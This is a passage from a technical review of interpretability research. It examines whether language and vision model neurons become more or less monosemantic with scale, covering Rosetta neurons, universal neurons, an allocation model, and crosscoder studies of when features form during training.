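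A model can still recognize a compound by combining several polysemantic neurons. In one layer, the summed activation of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers tested. This works because the three neurons all respond to that phrase but share few other triggers. Two different two-word phrases also can't end at the same token, so they never interfere by being active together. The apparently monosemantic neurons for general context, such as those for French text and Go code, were mostly in the middle layers.

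Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found the opposite pattern in Meta's OPT models, which they studied at sizes from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's dedicated neurons were mostly in the first half of the network. The researchers looked for "token detectors", neurons that fire at least 95% of the time on each of at most five tokens, with those tokens accounting for at least 95% of the neuron's activations. One such neuron detects four versions of "weather", with and without a capital letter or a leading space.

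Larger models had more token detectors, and the 66B model had 5,351. Each layer of that model detected at most about 1,500 tokens, but all the layers together detected more than 10,000, because each layer mostly detected tokens that the layers below it did not. Neurons that respond to particular two- and three-token phrases also became more common with size.

These results are easier to reconcile with Gurnee and colleagues' when the counts are converted to shares. OPT-66B has about 2.4 million neurons, so its token detectors make up only 0.2%. For a larger share of neurons, a few tokens triggered almost all activations, but the neurons didn't fire on those tokens reliably enough to count as token detectors. The same layers could still contain a great many polysemantic neurons.

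The number of "dead" neurons, which never fired in a sample of more than 20 million tokens of varied text, also rose with size. In some layers of the 66B model, all in the first half, over 70% of neurons were dead. Voita and colleagues think early layers handle a limited number of simple patterns, so a large model has more neurons than these layers need. They add that some of the dead neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in their sample.

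Training could also be responsible. OPT uses ReLU, and a ReLU neuron whose input is negative on every example gets no updates to its own weights, so it can stay dead indefinitely. The OPT models were trained on 180 billion tokens, about 1,400 per parameter for the 125M model and fewer than three for the 66B model. The study therefore can't separate the effects of size and training length.

The same problem affects another of the study's findings. The smaller OPT models have neurons that fire only at certain positions in the text, regardless of the words there. Ten of them in the second layer of the 125M model together cover every position. In some of these neurons, the firing positions form a repeating pattern, which is absent in models of 6.7B and above. But among the 125M models trained for the study, the pattern appeared only in the one trained for 300,000 batches, not in those trained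 for 50,000 or 150,000. The large models may lack the pattern because they were not trained long enough for their size.

The 350M OPT model did not follow the trend. It had no dead neurons, and its neurons did not specialize in a few tokens as those of the other models did. It normalizes its activations after each attention and MLP block, while the others do so before, and this seemingly minor design choice can evidently matter more than a large difference in size.

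### Explaining a typical neuron

A single neuron that detects French well is weak evidence about the average neuron. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write explanations of neurons, which they then scored. The scores fell sharply as the explained model grew, according to course notes in the Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*. OpenAI suggests in its summary of the work that this may be because later layers are harder to explain.

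Most explanations scored poorly. OpenAI released them for all 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2 model, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports high error rates even among the explanations to which GPT-4's method assigned the most confidence. A falling score could mean that neurons become more polysemantic, or that they start to represent things GPT-4 can't describe.

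One experiment suggests that single neurons are at least part of the problem. In one layer, the average neuron scored 0.147. Bills and colleagues searched for directions that were easy to explain, each a weighted combination of neurons, and these averaged 0.718. GPT-4 could therefore describe some of what the layer represented, though most individual neurons didn't correspond to it. The search selected directions for their high scores, so 0.718 isn't typical of the layer's features. The result covers a single layer and doesn't show how the mismatch changes with model size.

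*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reached a different conclusion by testing how well people could interpret 767 units from nine vision models with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters. For each unit, 30 participants saw nine images that strongly activated it and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time.

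People were right about 80% of the time for every model, and most of the differences between models weren't statistically significant. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest model. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million didn't help overall, though it seemed to make later layers easier to interpret and earlier layers harder.

The test measures whether people can predict a unit's response, which isn't quite the same as whether the unit is monosemantic. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, and the nine examples include both, a participant can correctly choose a new image of either one. The test was also easy, because the two new images came from the extreme ends of the unit's range. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose less extreme images, around the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy dropped sharply. They tried this on only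 two models with the same basic architecture, so it isn't known whether size matters on the harder test. The nine models span only a thirteenfold range of sizes and differ in architecture, which could hide a modest effect of size.

### Do larger models benefit from having fewer monosemantic neurons?

*Learning from Emergence* proposes that a decline in monosemantic neurons is a key reason why larger models perform better. In this account, a small network relies on something like rote memory, with single neurons storing particular associations, while a large network has room for more general methods that use many neurons at once.

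The main evidence comes from switching off neurons. When Gurnee and colleagues set a French neuron to zero, the loss on French text rose by 8% in the 70M Pythia model but by only 0.2% in the 6.9B model. *Learning from Emergence* repeats the experiment at 70M, 1B and 6.9B parameters and finds a similar result.

This doesn't show that the larger model has fewer monosemantic neurons. In all three models, switching off the neuron mainly harmed performance on French text, which suggests that the neuron in the 6.9B model is monosemantic too. The larger model could even have more French neurons than the small one. If a small model has one French neuron and a large model has ten that do the same job, switching off one removes all of that function in the small model but only a tenth of it in the large one. Gurnee and colleagues raise redundancy as a possible reason why switching off neurons for facts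 about people had little effect.

The explanation may also be simpler: every neuron, monosemantic or not, contributes less in a larger network. This would roughly fit the results, since the effect on the loss was 40 times smaller in the 6.9B model, which has 43 times as many neurons. A better experiment would switch off random neurons for comparison, and switch off French neurons in groups to see how many the large model has.

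The 2025 follow-up, *Learning Towards Emergence*, offers more direct evidence. It scores 1,000 random neurons from each of six Pythia models, and the scores fall as the models grow. A neuron's score is the squared deviation of its activation from its mean, divided by its variance and averaged over inputs that contain the neuron's best-matching feature.

The trouble is that each dataset has only nine features to choose from, such as nine languages. Suppose these are equally common and a neuron is on for all French passages and off for the rest. Its mean is 1/9 and its variance is 8/81, so its score for French is

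$$\frac{(1 - 1/9)^2}{8/81} = 8$$

A neuron that responds only to questions, which are equally common in every language, scores about 1 for each language. That is the lowest possible value for a best match, even though the neuron is just as monosemantic. So the average could fall just because larger models use a smaller share of their neurons to tell languages apart. The score is also higher for neurons that are rarely active, but Zimmermann and colleagues found no meaningful link between how sparsely a vision unit activates and how easily people interpret it.

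### Suppressing monosemantic neurons

Both papers also try to improve models by making their neurons less monosemantic. *Learning from Emergence* does this while fine-tuning existing models. For BERT, an older language model, the average score on a set of language tasks rose from 79.6 to 80.2 before any tuning of the method's settings. But a simpler method, which made neurons slightly more monosemantic by the paper's measurements, raised it to 79.8. On one of three image models, the two methods produced identical gains. Both methods replace a highly active neuron's value with its average, so later layers have to learn to work without the original value. This may explain the gains, regardless of the effect on monosemanticity.

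*Learning Towards Emergence* applies the idea to pretraining, the main stage of training. Its Pythia models, with 70M, 410M and 2.8B parameters, were trained for 14,300 steps, a tenth of the usual number. The training loss penalized the 2% of activations with the highest monosemanticity scores in two middle layers. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 1.0% to 4.7% higher, in relative terms, than with ordinary training.

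These gains are weak evidence. On ARC-Challenge, one of the three benchmarks, every model scored below 25%, about the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. On ARC-Easy, where the models clearly beat guessing, suppression lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons. For the 2.8B model without worked examples in the prompt, accuracy fell from 52.2% to 50.4%. Small gains at below-chance accuracy do little to support the paper's suggestion that suppression may help mainly with harder tasks.

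Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random activations during training, did as well as suppression in one of the six main comparisons. The suppression method from 2023 did much worse than ordinary training in all six, lowering average accuracy by 3.5% to 16%. The new penalty also acts on the residual stream rather than on MLP neurons, so a coordinate with a high score is less likely to correspond to a feature.

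Even a large and reliable benefit from suppression wouldn't establish why bigger models perform better, because the experiment compares models of the same size with and without it. A change that helps at one size may not be what happens as models grow. Dropout, for example, can improve a model, but it doesn't explain why larger models perform better. In Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks, the number of monosemantic neurons could vary widely with almost no change in the loss.

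### Why the results point in different directions

The studies disagree partly because they ask about different neurons and different properties of them:

| Study | Models | Neurons examined | Inputs or outputs | Trend with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues, probing | Pythia, 70M to 6.9B | Best for each feature | Inputs | More concentrated on average, but mixed |
| Gurnee and colleagues, switching off | Pythia, 70M and 6.9B | A French neuron | Outputs | Smaller effect |
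| Voita and colleagues | OPT, 125M to 66B | All that pass a test | Inputs | More token detectors and dead neurons |
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 family | Average neuron | Inputs | Lower explanation scores |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | Vision, 6.8M to 89M | Random sample | Inputs | No clear change |
| *Learning Towards Emergence* | Pythia, 70M to 6.9B | Random sample | Inputs | Lower monosemanticity scores |

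If a larger model adds more polysemantic neurons than monosemantic ones, its average neuron can get harder to explain even while it has better neurons for particular features. The share of neurons of a given type also depends on whether dead neurons are counted. If 70% of a layer never fires and 10% of its neurons are token detectors, the detectors make up a third of the active neurons.

Even for a single neuron, the apparent effect of model size depends on whether we look at its inputs or its outputs. The French neuron in the 6.9B model responds about as selectively to French as the one in the 70M model, but removing it changes the loss far less.

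In 2026, Dravid and colleagues found that neurons divide into two populations whose selectivity changes in opposite directions as models grow, so an average across all neurons can hide both changes.

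## Neurons that recur across separately trained models

If two networks start from different random weights and both develop a neuron that fires on the same inputs, that neuron probably reflects something in the data rather than an accident of one training run. Researchers can find such neurons without labels or a list of features by running the same inputs through both models and comparing the activations. Dravid and others named them "Rosetta neurons" in *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), which matched units across eight vision models. Some responded to a person's head or hand, others to contours or shading. In June 2026, Dravid and colleagues counted these neurons in models of increasing size, which makes theirs the most direct study so far of how neurons change with scale.

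### Universal neurons in GPT-2

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, the forerunner in language models, compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. For each neuron in one model, the researchers computed its correlation with every neuron in the other four over 100 million tokens and kept the highest value from each model. Because some correlation would appear even if individual neurons had no special role, they repeated the search after replacing the other models' neurons with random mixtures of the neurons in the same layer. They then subtracted these baseline correlations from the original ones, and called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged across the four models, was above 0.5.

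In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (just over 1%) counted as universal, compared with 4.16% in the smaller GPT-2 small. In Pythia-160M, which has exactly as many neurons as GPT-2 small, the share was 1.26%. These results leave open whether universal neurons become rarer as models grow, because two models of the same size differed as much as two models of different sizes.

Most universal neurons had a clear meaning. One fires when the previous token contains a comma, another in medical text, and another on places in Canada. Many had near-duplicates in the same model, including 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text.

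*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed five GPT-2 small models through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% at step 100,000 to 5.56% at step 200,000 and 5.71% at step 300,000, and over 80% of those found at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. The paper also reports that switching off all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions far more than switching off all the others. This is surprising, because the others make up about 95% of the MLP neurons, and it needs replication before anyone relies on it.

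### How the matching works

Dravid and colleagues compared models from different families, which split text into tokens differently. To line up the activations, they kept only the token boundaries that both models share. For example, if one model splits "Rosetta neurons" into "Ros", "etta", " neur" and "ons", and another splits it into "Rosetta" and " neurons", the shared boundaries leave two spans, "Rosetta" and " neurons". For the first model, the researchers averaged each neuron's activation over the two tokens in each span. They located the boundaries by byte position, so the method works for any pair of tokenizers.

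They then compute the Pearson correlation between every neuron $u$ in one model and every neuron $v$ in the other:

$$\text{sim}(u, v) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{m^u_t - \mu_u}{\sigma_u} \cdot \frac{m^v_t - \mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

Here $m^u_t$ is the activation of $u$ on span $t$, and $\mu_u$ and $\sigma_u$ are its mean and standard deviation. The text is a sample of about 10 million tokens from the Pile. Two neurons score 1 if their activations rise and fall together exactly, even if one is always ten times as strong.

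Neuron $u$ in the first model and neuron $v$ in the second count as a match only if $v$ is the neuron in the second model that correlates most strongly with $u$, and $u$ is the neuron in the first model that correlates most strongly with $v$. Unlike the GPT-2 study's rule, this one sets no minimum correlation.

Mutual matching doesn't exclude chance by itself. In an $N \times N$ table of independent random numbers, each entry has a probability of $1/(2N-1)$ of being the largest in both its row and its column, so about $N/2$ pairs would match by chance. Real correlations are not independent, so the number of chance matches has to be measured. When the researchers shuffled one model's activations so that they no longer lined up with the same text, only about 20 to 100 pairs remained, and the number did not grow systematically with model size. Untrained networks also produced few matches and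 no trend with size. The matches in trained networks therefore come from shared responses to the same inputs, and having more neurons to choose from does not explain why larger models have more matches.

For vision, the team matched image generators with image recognition models on 50,000 generated images, after resampling the activations to a common grid. To check whether using generated images skewed the results, they also matched two recognition models on both real and generated images. The generated images yielded about 93% as many matched pairs as the real images did.

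### The count grows and the share shrinks

The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and had roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. The vision models had 80 million to 5 billion. For each comparison, the researchers chose models of about the same size from different families, counted the Rosetta neurons, and fitted

$$R = cN^{\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the average number of neurons in the matched models. The exponent $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7 in both language and vision. Any exponent below 1 means that the count grows more slowly than the network. For the full range of the language models, from about 40,000 neurons to 2 million, it gives:

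| Exponent | Rosetta neurons multiply by | Share falls to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 14% of its earlier value |
| 0.6 | 10 | 21% |
| 0.7 | 15 | 31% |

The fits look excellent, with $R^2$ around 0.99, but each curve has only three to six points. The comparison of Pythia with GPT-2 has three, and almost any smooth growth looks like a power law on three points. The similarity of the exponents across different pairs of families is more persuasive. The exponents also stayed in the same range when the team required a neuron to recur in three families, and when they accepted neurons that were only among each other's few closest matches.

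Dead neurons are one of several things besides polysemanticity that could lower the share, because they can't match anything but still count toward $N$. Voita and colleagues found more of them in larger OPT models. Dead neurons can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia and GPT-2 use a smoother nonlinearity than OPT's ReLU, and the comparison between them gave an exponent in the same range.

The fixed text sample could also affect the results. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens appears only about ten times in the sample, so its neuron's correlations depend on those few occurrences. If larger models have more neurons for such features, the method will miss more of them. As the team increased the sample from 1,000 to 100 million tokens for one pair, Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B, the set of matches became steadily more stable. They did not report whether smaller models need less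 text to produce stable matches.

Larger models in families such as Pythia were also trained on fewer tokens per parameter. If the share of recurring neurons rises during training, as Nandan and colleagues found, larger models may have a smaller share partly because they were trained less relative to their size.

DINOv3, a family of vision models from Meta, didn't follow the law. Its number of Rosetta neurons neither rose nor fell consistently with model size, although its predecessor DINOv2 fitted the pattern. DINOv3's training includes an extra constraint that keeps some internal statistics close to their values from earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect this constraint changes how features are arranged among neurons.

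### Two populations that diverge

The study found that Rosetta neurons become more selective as models grow, while other neurons do not. It calls this the Neuron Polarization Effect.

For language models, the evidence is the excess kurtosis of each neuron's output weights, which is high when the neuron promotes or suppresses a small set of tokens. In Pythia, the mean excess kurtosis of Rosetta neurons rose with model size, while that of the other neurons fell slightly and stayed near zero. OPT and Qwen2.5 showed the same general pattern.

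Part of the rise may be a side effect of width. Kurtosis depends on how far a few similarities stand out from the rest, and in a wider model the rest are smaller, because random directions in $d$ dimensions have cosine similarities of around $1/\sqrt{d}$. For example, a neuron that has a similarity of 0.2 with ten tokens out of 50,000 and is otherwise random has an excess kurtosis of about 0.15 at a width of 768 and about 7.5 at a width of 5,120. Real token vectors aren't random, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Width could not produce the gap between the two groups at a single model size, but it could make the gap widen as models grow.

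The vision results don't have this problem. GPT-5.4 judged whether each neuron was monosemantic, meaning that the images that most activated it shared one visual feature. It judged five sets of 100 Rosetta neurons and five sets of 100 other neurons at each model size. In OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the image generators, the fraction judged monosemantic rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and fell for the other neurons.

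To check the judge, the team showed it the top 20 images for each of 100 random neurons and had it predict which of ten new images would activate that neuron. Over five trials, it was right 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But as with Zimmermann and colleagues' test of people, predicting a neuron's activations isn't the same as telling whether it has one feature or two. The check also used only the smallest OpenCLIP model. If the judge recognizes features more easily in small models than in large ones, its errors could create a trend with model size. However, a judge that was just less accurate on larger models would lower the scores of both groups, and the Rosetta scores went up.

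### Code, mathematics and a JavaScript neuron

The types of text that most activate Rosetta neurons also change with model size. For each Rosetta neuron in Pythia, Dravid and colleagues collected the 20 passages that activated it most and sorted them into five types of text. They then divided each type's share of these passages by its share of all tokens in the sample. Code makes up about 12% of the sample, so if 24% of the top passages were code, the ratio would be 2.

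In larger models, code and mathematics made up more of the top passages, and general prose and conversation made up less. Random samples of 1,000 other neurons showed no such shift. Qwen2.5 gave similar results. The Pythia models all trained on the same text, so the shift among them did not come from larger models seeing more code.

The researchers interpret this to mean that larger models have clean neurons for rarer features. The categories support that only loosely, because specialized text is not always rare. Conversation makes up about 4% of the sample, a third as much as code, yet its share of the top passages declined. A better test would estimate how often each neuron's feature occurs.

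The researchers also closely examined unit 11168 in layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B, a neuron that responds to JavaScript. The training set of CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions in six programming languages, contains about 16 million tokens of JavaScript, around 6% of the total. The researchers ranked all the functions by the neuron's average activation and took the top 16 million tokens. This selection had an F1 score of 0.98, so it was almost entirely JavaScript and included almost all the JavaScript in the set. A non-Rosetta neuron from the same layer, whose top passages had also looked like JavaScript, scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for a random selection. It also fired on PHP and other web code.

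The code selected by the Rosetta neuron was nearly as useful for training as the true JavaScript set. The team trained GPT-2's 1.5-billion-parameter model further on each set and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript (perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss, so lower is better). Perplexity was 3.02 with the Rosetta neuron's selection, 3.01 with the true JavaScript set and 3.59 with a random selection. The researchers chose both neurons before looking at CodeSearchNet, so they couldn't have picked them for their results on it. However, they picked the Rosetta neuron that responded most strongly among those labelled as JavaScript and compared it with only one other neuron, so the result shows that a Rosetta neuron can be this selective but not whether most are.

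### The allocation model

To explain why recurring neurons grow more slowly than the network, Dravid and colleagues built a model in which features compete to be isolated in single neurons. It resembles the capacity budget of Scherlis and colleagues, but measures something different. For each feature $r$, take the neuron that represents it most cleanly. The feature's isolation is

$$s_r = \frac{\text{variance due to feature } r}{\text{variance due to other features and noise}}$$

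If $s_r$ is above 1, the feature accounts for more of the neuron's variance than everything else combined, so each neuron can have at most one such feature. At $s_r = 3$, for example, the feature accounts for three quarters of the variance.

The model assumes that separately trained networks learn the same features but mix the less important ones differently. If both networks have a neuron for a feature with isolation $s$, the two neurons share the signal from that feature and nothing else, so their correlation is

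$$\frac{1}{1 + 1/s} = \frac{s}{1+s}$$

This is 0.75 when $s = 3$ but only 0.09 when $s = 0.1$. Features therefore produce matches when they are cleanly isolated, but mostly don't when they are badly mixed.

Features are ranked by importance, which falls as $w_r = r^{-\beta}$ with $\beta > 1$. The model treats training as if it solved

$$\max_{s_r \ge 0} \sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

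The logarithm comes from the information that a noisy reading gives about a feature. It gives diminishing returns, so raising $s$ from 0 to 1 gives the same gain as raising it from 1 to 3 or from 3 to 7. The budget is proportional to $N$ because the total variance of the activations grows with the number of neurons, while the noise in each neuron has a fixed minimum. The constant $\kappa$ sets the budget per neuron.

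At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that has any. Differentiating the objective gives

$$\frac{w_r}{1+s_r} = \lambda$$

Let $r_0$ be the rank at which isolation reaches zero. There $w_r = \lambda$, so $\lambda = r_0^{-\beta}$, and for every more important feature

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1$$

The isolation of all these features has to add up to the budget. Treating rank as continuous and integrating $s_r$ from rank 1 to rank $r_0$ gives

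$$\frac{r_0^{\beta} - \beta r_0}{\beta - 1} + 1 = \kappa N$$

For large networks the term $r_0^{\beta}$ dominates, so $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. Now suppose a feature produces a Rosetta neuron when its isolation is at least some threshold $\tau > 1$. Setting $s_r = \tau$ gives the rank of the last such feature, which is also the number of Rosetta neurons:

$$R = \frac{r_0}{(1+\tau)^{1/\beta}} \propto N^{1/\beta}$$

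An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to $\beta \approx 1.67$.

With $\beta = 2$ and $\kappa = 1$, the budget equation simplifies to $(r_0 - 1)^2 = N$. If $\tau = 3$, the model gives:

| | 10,000 neurons | 1,000,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Rosetta neurons | about 50 | about 500 |
| Share of all neurons | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Isolation of the 10th feature | 101 | about 10,000 |
| Isolation of the 200th feature | 0 | 24 |
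| Average isolation of Rosetta features | about 200 | about 2,000 |
| Isolation left over, per other neuron | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

The larger network isolates new features, such as the 200th, but uses most of its extra budget to isolate the most important ones further. The isolation left for all other features grows only tenfold and is spread over a hundred times as many neurons. The model therefore predicts two diverging populations.

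The measured exponents are a weak test of this account, because any exponent between 0 and 1 corresponds to some $\beta$ above 1, and nobody has measured $\beta$ independently. In a simulation, the researchers gave artificial neurons the predicted isolation, and their matching procedure recovered the predicted exponents to within about 0.05. This confirms that matching counts isolated features if the allocation is right, but it doesn't show that training produces that allocation.

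The budget also fixes the average isolation per neuron at $\kappa$ for every network size, but the model predicts that a shrinking minority of neurons accounts for nearly all of the isolation.

A bigger concern is that isolation has no upper limit. In the example, the most important feature takes roughly half the budget, so one neuron would carry about half the variance of all the network's activations, which seems unrealistic. If $s_r$ had a fixed ceiling, the budget would go to less important features once the top ones reached it. In large enough networks, the Rosetta count would then grow in proportion to $N$, and the share would stop shrinking. Scherlis and colleagues' model has such a ceiling, since no feature can get more than one dimension. The sublinear law follows from the absence of a ceiling as much as from competition between features, and the study doesn't test on real networks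 whether isolation lacks a ceiling.

### What correlation matching favors

Matching by correlation tends to pick out selective neurons, so some of the difference between Rosetta neurons and the rest comes from the method. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) calculate that if a neuron mixes $n$ uncorrelated features equally, its correlation with a neuron for just one of them is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.58 for three features. Two networks can also have identical features but group them differently. If one network has neurons for features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while the other has neurons for 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, the best matches have a correlation of only 0.5.

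Experiments compared pairs of toy networks with 64 features and up to 32 neurons. Almost every neuron in one network combined the pair's shared features differently from any neuron in the other. Sparse autoencoders trained on the larger toy networks had dictionary entries that matched across seeds much better than the neurons did. The same was true in three of the four layers tested in full-sized vision models. Non-Rosetta neurons, which have no close match in other networks, may therefore still represent many features that those networks share.

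This bias explains a gap between the two populations at any one size, but not necessarily why the gap widens as models grow. The bias could be stronger in larger models, however. To be its partner's best match, a neuron must correlate with it more strongly than about 40,000 other neurons do in the smallest models and 2 million in the largest. If only the cleanest neurons meet this stricter requirement, Rosetta neurons will look more selective in larger models even if neurons in general haven't changed. Comparing only pairs with similar correlations at every size would help settle this, but Dravid and colleagues don't report such a comparison. No independent replication of their study seems to have appeared by December 2026.

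It's also possible for a neuron to recur without being monosemantic. Longon and colleagues point out that separate networks might settle on similar mixtures of features. A mathematical result from Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, makes this more plausible, because it explains why individual neurons line up without assuming that each has one meaning. They consider two networks whose activations in two adjacent layers are the same up to a linear transformation and a constant shift. If a task can't be done well without the nonlinear effect of at least $k$ neurons in the first of these layers, and the layer has $d$ neurons, then under some further conditions the share that must match individually is at least

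$$\frac{k}{d}$$

If a task requires 1,000 neurons in a layer of 4,000, at least a quarter of the layer must match across separately trained models. In a layer of 8,000, the minimum drops to an eighth. These are lower bounds, so the actual share could stay the same. But wider layers may have more neurons than the task requires, which would be another reason for the share to shrink.

The unmatched neurons needn't be polysemantic either. If one model has three near-identical neurons for a word and the other has one, only one of the three can be part of a mutual pair. The other two count as non-Rosetta even if they respond only to that word. If larger models contain more duplicates, that will also lower their share of Rosetta neurons.

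### The average neuron

Rosetta neurons are a minority whose share shrinks as models grow, so they have less effect on the overall share of monosemantic neurons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of a small model's neurons are Rosetta neurons, and that 60% of those are monosemantic, compared with 30% of the others. In a large model, 2% are Rosetta neurons, and the rates are 80% and 25%. The overall share of monosemantic neurons then falls from 33% to 26%, even though Rosetta neurons are monosemantic more often.

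If the small model has 40,000 neurons and the large one 2 million, the number of monosemantic neurons still rises from about 13,000 to about 520,000. Most of these are not Rosetta neurons in either model, because non-Rosetta neurons are far more numerous. The effect of model size on a typical neuron therefore depends mainly on the non-Rosetta majority. In the vision models, the judge rated this majority as less monosemantic as model size increased. The evidence from language models is weaker, because low output kurtosis doesn't show that a neuron responds to unrelated inputs.

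This could explain why larger models looked better under Gurnee and colleagues' sparse probes, which find the best neuron for each feature, than under Bills and colleagues' explanation scores for average neurons.

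## When features appear during a training run

The studies of recurring neurons mostly compared finished models. To find out when features form, researchers have to look at the same model at many checkpoints. If they already have a feature in mind, such as whether a noun is plural, they can train a probe at each checkpoint and see when it starts to work. To find features nobody has thought of, they need a dictionary of features, such as one learned by a sparse autoencoder. They then have to match the features across checkpoints, because entry 500 in one autoencoder doesn't correspond to entry 500 in another.

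### Following a feature from one checkpoint to the next

The simplest approach compares the mix of features at different checkpoints without following individual ones. In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) trained a separate autoencoder at each of six checkpoints of a 1.8-billion-parameter Japanese and English model, then sorted the first 100 entries of each dictionary by hand. Entries with no clear meaning became steadily rarer. Entries for single tokens became more common up to the middle of training, and entries for broader concepts became more common after that. With 100 entries, a share of 30% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the method can detect only large shifts, and it can't show when a particular feature formed.

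Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, also trained separate autoencoders, but paired their entries. They recorded every entry's activations on the same 20,000 tokens and chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. A pair counts as the same feature if its correlation is at least 0.5.

Matching errors accumulate over a series of checkpoints. Paulo and Belrose could match only 42% of entries between two dictionaries for the same finished Pythia-160M model. If every entry had an independent 42% chance of a match each time, only 1.3% would be matched in five comparisons in a row, even if the model never changed. The real loss is smaller, because some entries recur in almost every run and matching at a correlation of 0.5 is a different test from theirs. Still, a feature that seems to disappear may be present in the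 model but unmatched.

In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) use a method called SAE-Track to avoid matching features between checkpoints. It starts each checkpoint's autoencoder from the finished autoencoder of the previous checkpoint, so entry 500 in one corresponds to entry 500 in the next. Later autoencoders need less than a twentieth of the usual training. They justify the method by proving, under some assumptions, that one training step changes the model's activations only slightly. But later Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the changes between them can be much larger.

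SAE-Track also does not establish why some entries responded to one token early in training and to a different token or concept later. The model's feature may have changed meaning, or that feature may have disappeared and the autoencoder may have reused its entry for a new one.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for all checkpoints at once. If $a^t(x)$ is the model's activation vector at checkpoint $t$ for a token $x$, the version that Ge and colleagues used computes

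$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t W_{\text{enc}}^{t}\,a^{t}(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^{t}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}^{t}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}^{t}$$

The encoder adds up evidence from every checkpoint to get a single list of feature strengths, $f(x)$. Each checkpoint then has its own decoder, which uses that list to rebuild the activations at that checkpoint. Column $i$ of the decoder, $d_i^t$, is the direction of feature $i$ at checkpoint $t$. Training minimizes

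$$\sum_t \lVert a^t(x) - \hat{a}^t(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_t \sum_i \Omega\big(f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i^t\rVert\big)$$

where $\Omega$ rises with its input and then levels off.

The length of $d_i^t$, called the decoder norm, shows whether the feature exists at checkpoint $t$. Suppose a feature has strength 3 on some token but doesn't exist yet at step 64. If its decoder norm at step 64 were 0.5, the decoder would add a vector of length 1.5 that isn't in the real activations. This would add 2.25 to the squared error of an otherwise perfect reconstruction and increase the sparsity penalty. Training therefore shrinks the norm toward zero at step 64 and leaves it large at checkpoints where the feature helps reconstruct the activations.

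To check this, Ge and colleagues trained probes at each checkpoint to predict from the activations whether each feature was active. The probes' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with the decoder norms, so features with longer decoder vectors were easier to detect. Norms don't fall exactly to zero, though, because the design leaves a small positive value for absent features.

A norm can also change because all the activations grow or shrink. In layer 5 of Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues measured an average activation length of 40.4 at step 10,000 and 17.8 at the end of training. Norms from different checkpoints are therefore comparable only if the activations have a common scale. For this reason, He and colleagues rescaled the weights at every checkpoint when they applied a crosscoder to weights.

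Because all checkpoints share one list of strengths, a crosscoder can't easily represent a feature that gradually changes its meaning. If a model's feature for dogs later expands to include wolves, the crosscoder may show one feature fading and another emerging.

### The turn around step 1,000

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They used 32 checkpoints of each model, including all 20 before step 10,000. The dictionary had 98,304 entries for the small model and 32,768 for the large one.

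Most features in both models followed one of two patterns. In the first, features existed before training began, and their norms dropped around step 128, recovered, and then slowly declined. An untrained network can have features because it gives each token its own random vector, and therefore its own direction. Most features in the first two layers of Pythia-160M were of this kind.

The other features began to form around step 1,000, or possibly earlier, between Pythia's checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000. These 488 steps matter more than an equal number of earlier steps because Pythia's learning rate was still rising and didn't peak until step 1,430. If it rose linearly from zero, the learning rates of all steps up to 1,000 add up to 3.8 times the total up to step 512. Some of the apparent suddenness may come from this jump between neighboring checkpoints.

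Most features that emerged in Pythia-160M had decoder norms above a threshold of 0.3 at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Eleven of those checkpoints come before step 1,000, so a feature whose norm is near zero at all eleven can exceed 60% only if it passes the threshold by step 2,000. Most of the features that emerged therefore formed within the first 1.4% of training and then lasted.

The features' directions also changed sharply around step 1,000. A typical feature's direction before that step was nearly perpendicular to its direction afterward, and it then rotated more slowly for the rest of training. The researchers call this a universal turning point, but they measured it on features that emerged during training. The decoder vectors of these features were close to zero before step 1,000, so their directions before then mean little. The slower rotation afterward is better evidence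 of a real change.

The model's loss falls steeply well before step 1,000, even though few new features have formed by then. The researchers compared the model's predictions with the real frequencies of single tokens and token pairs, and found that the predictions quickly came to match both. The early improvement therefore seems to come mostly from learning which tokens are common and which ones tend to follow each other.

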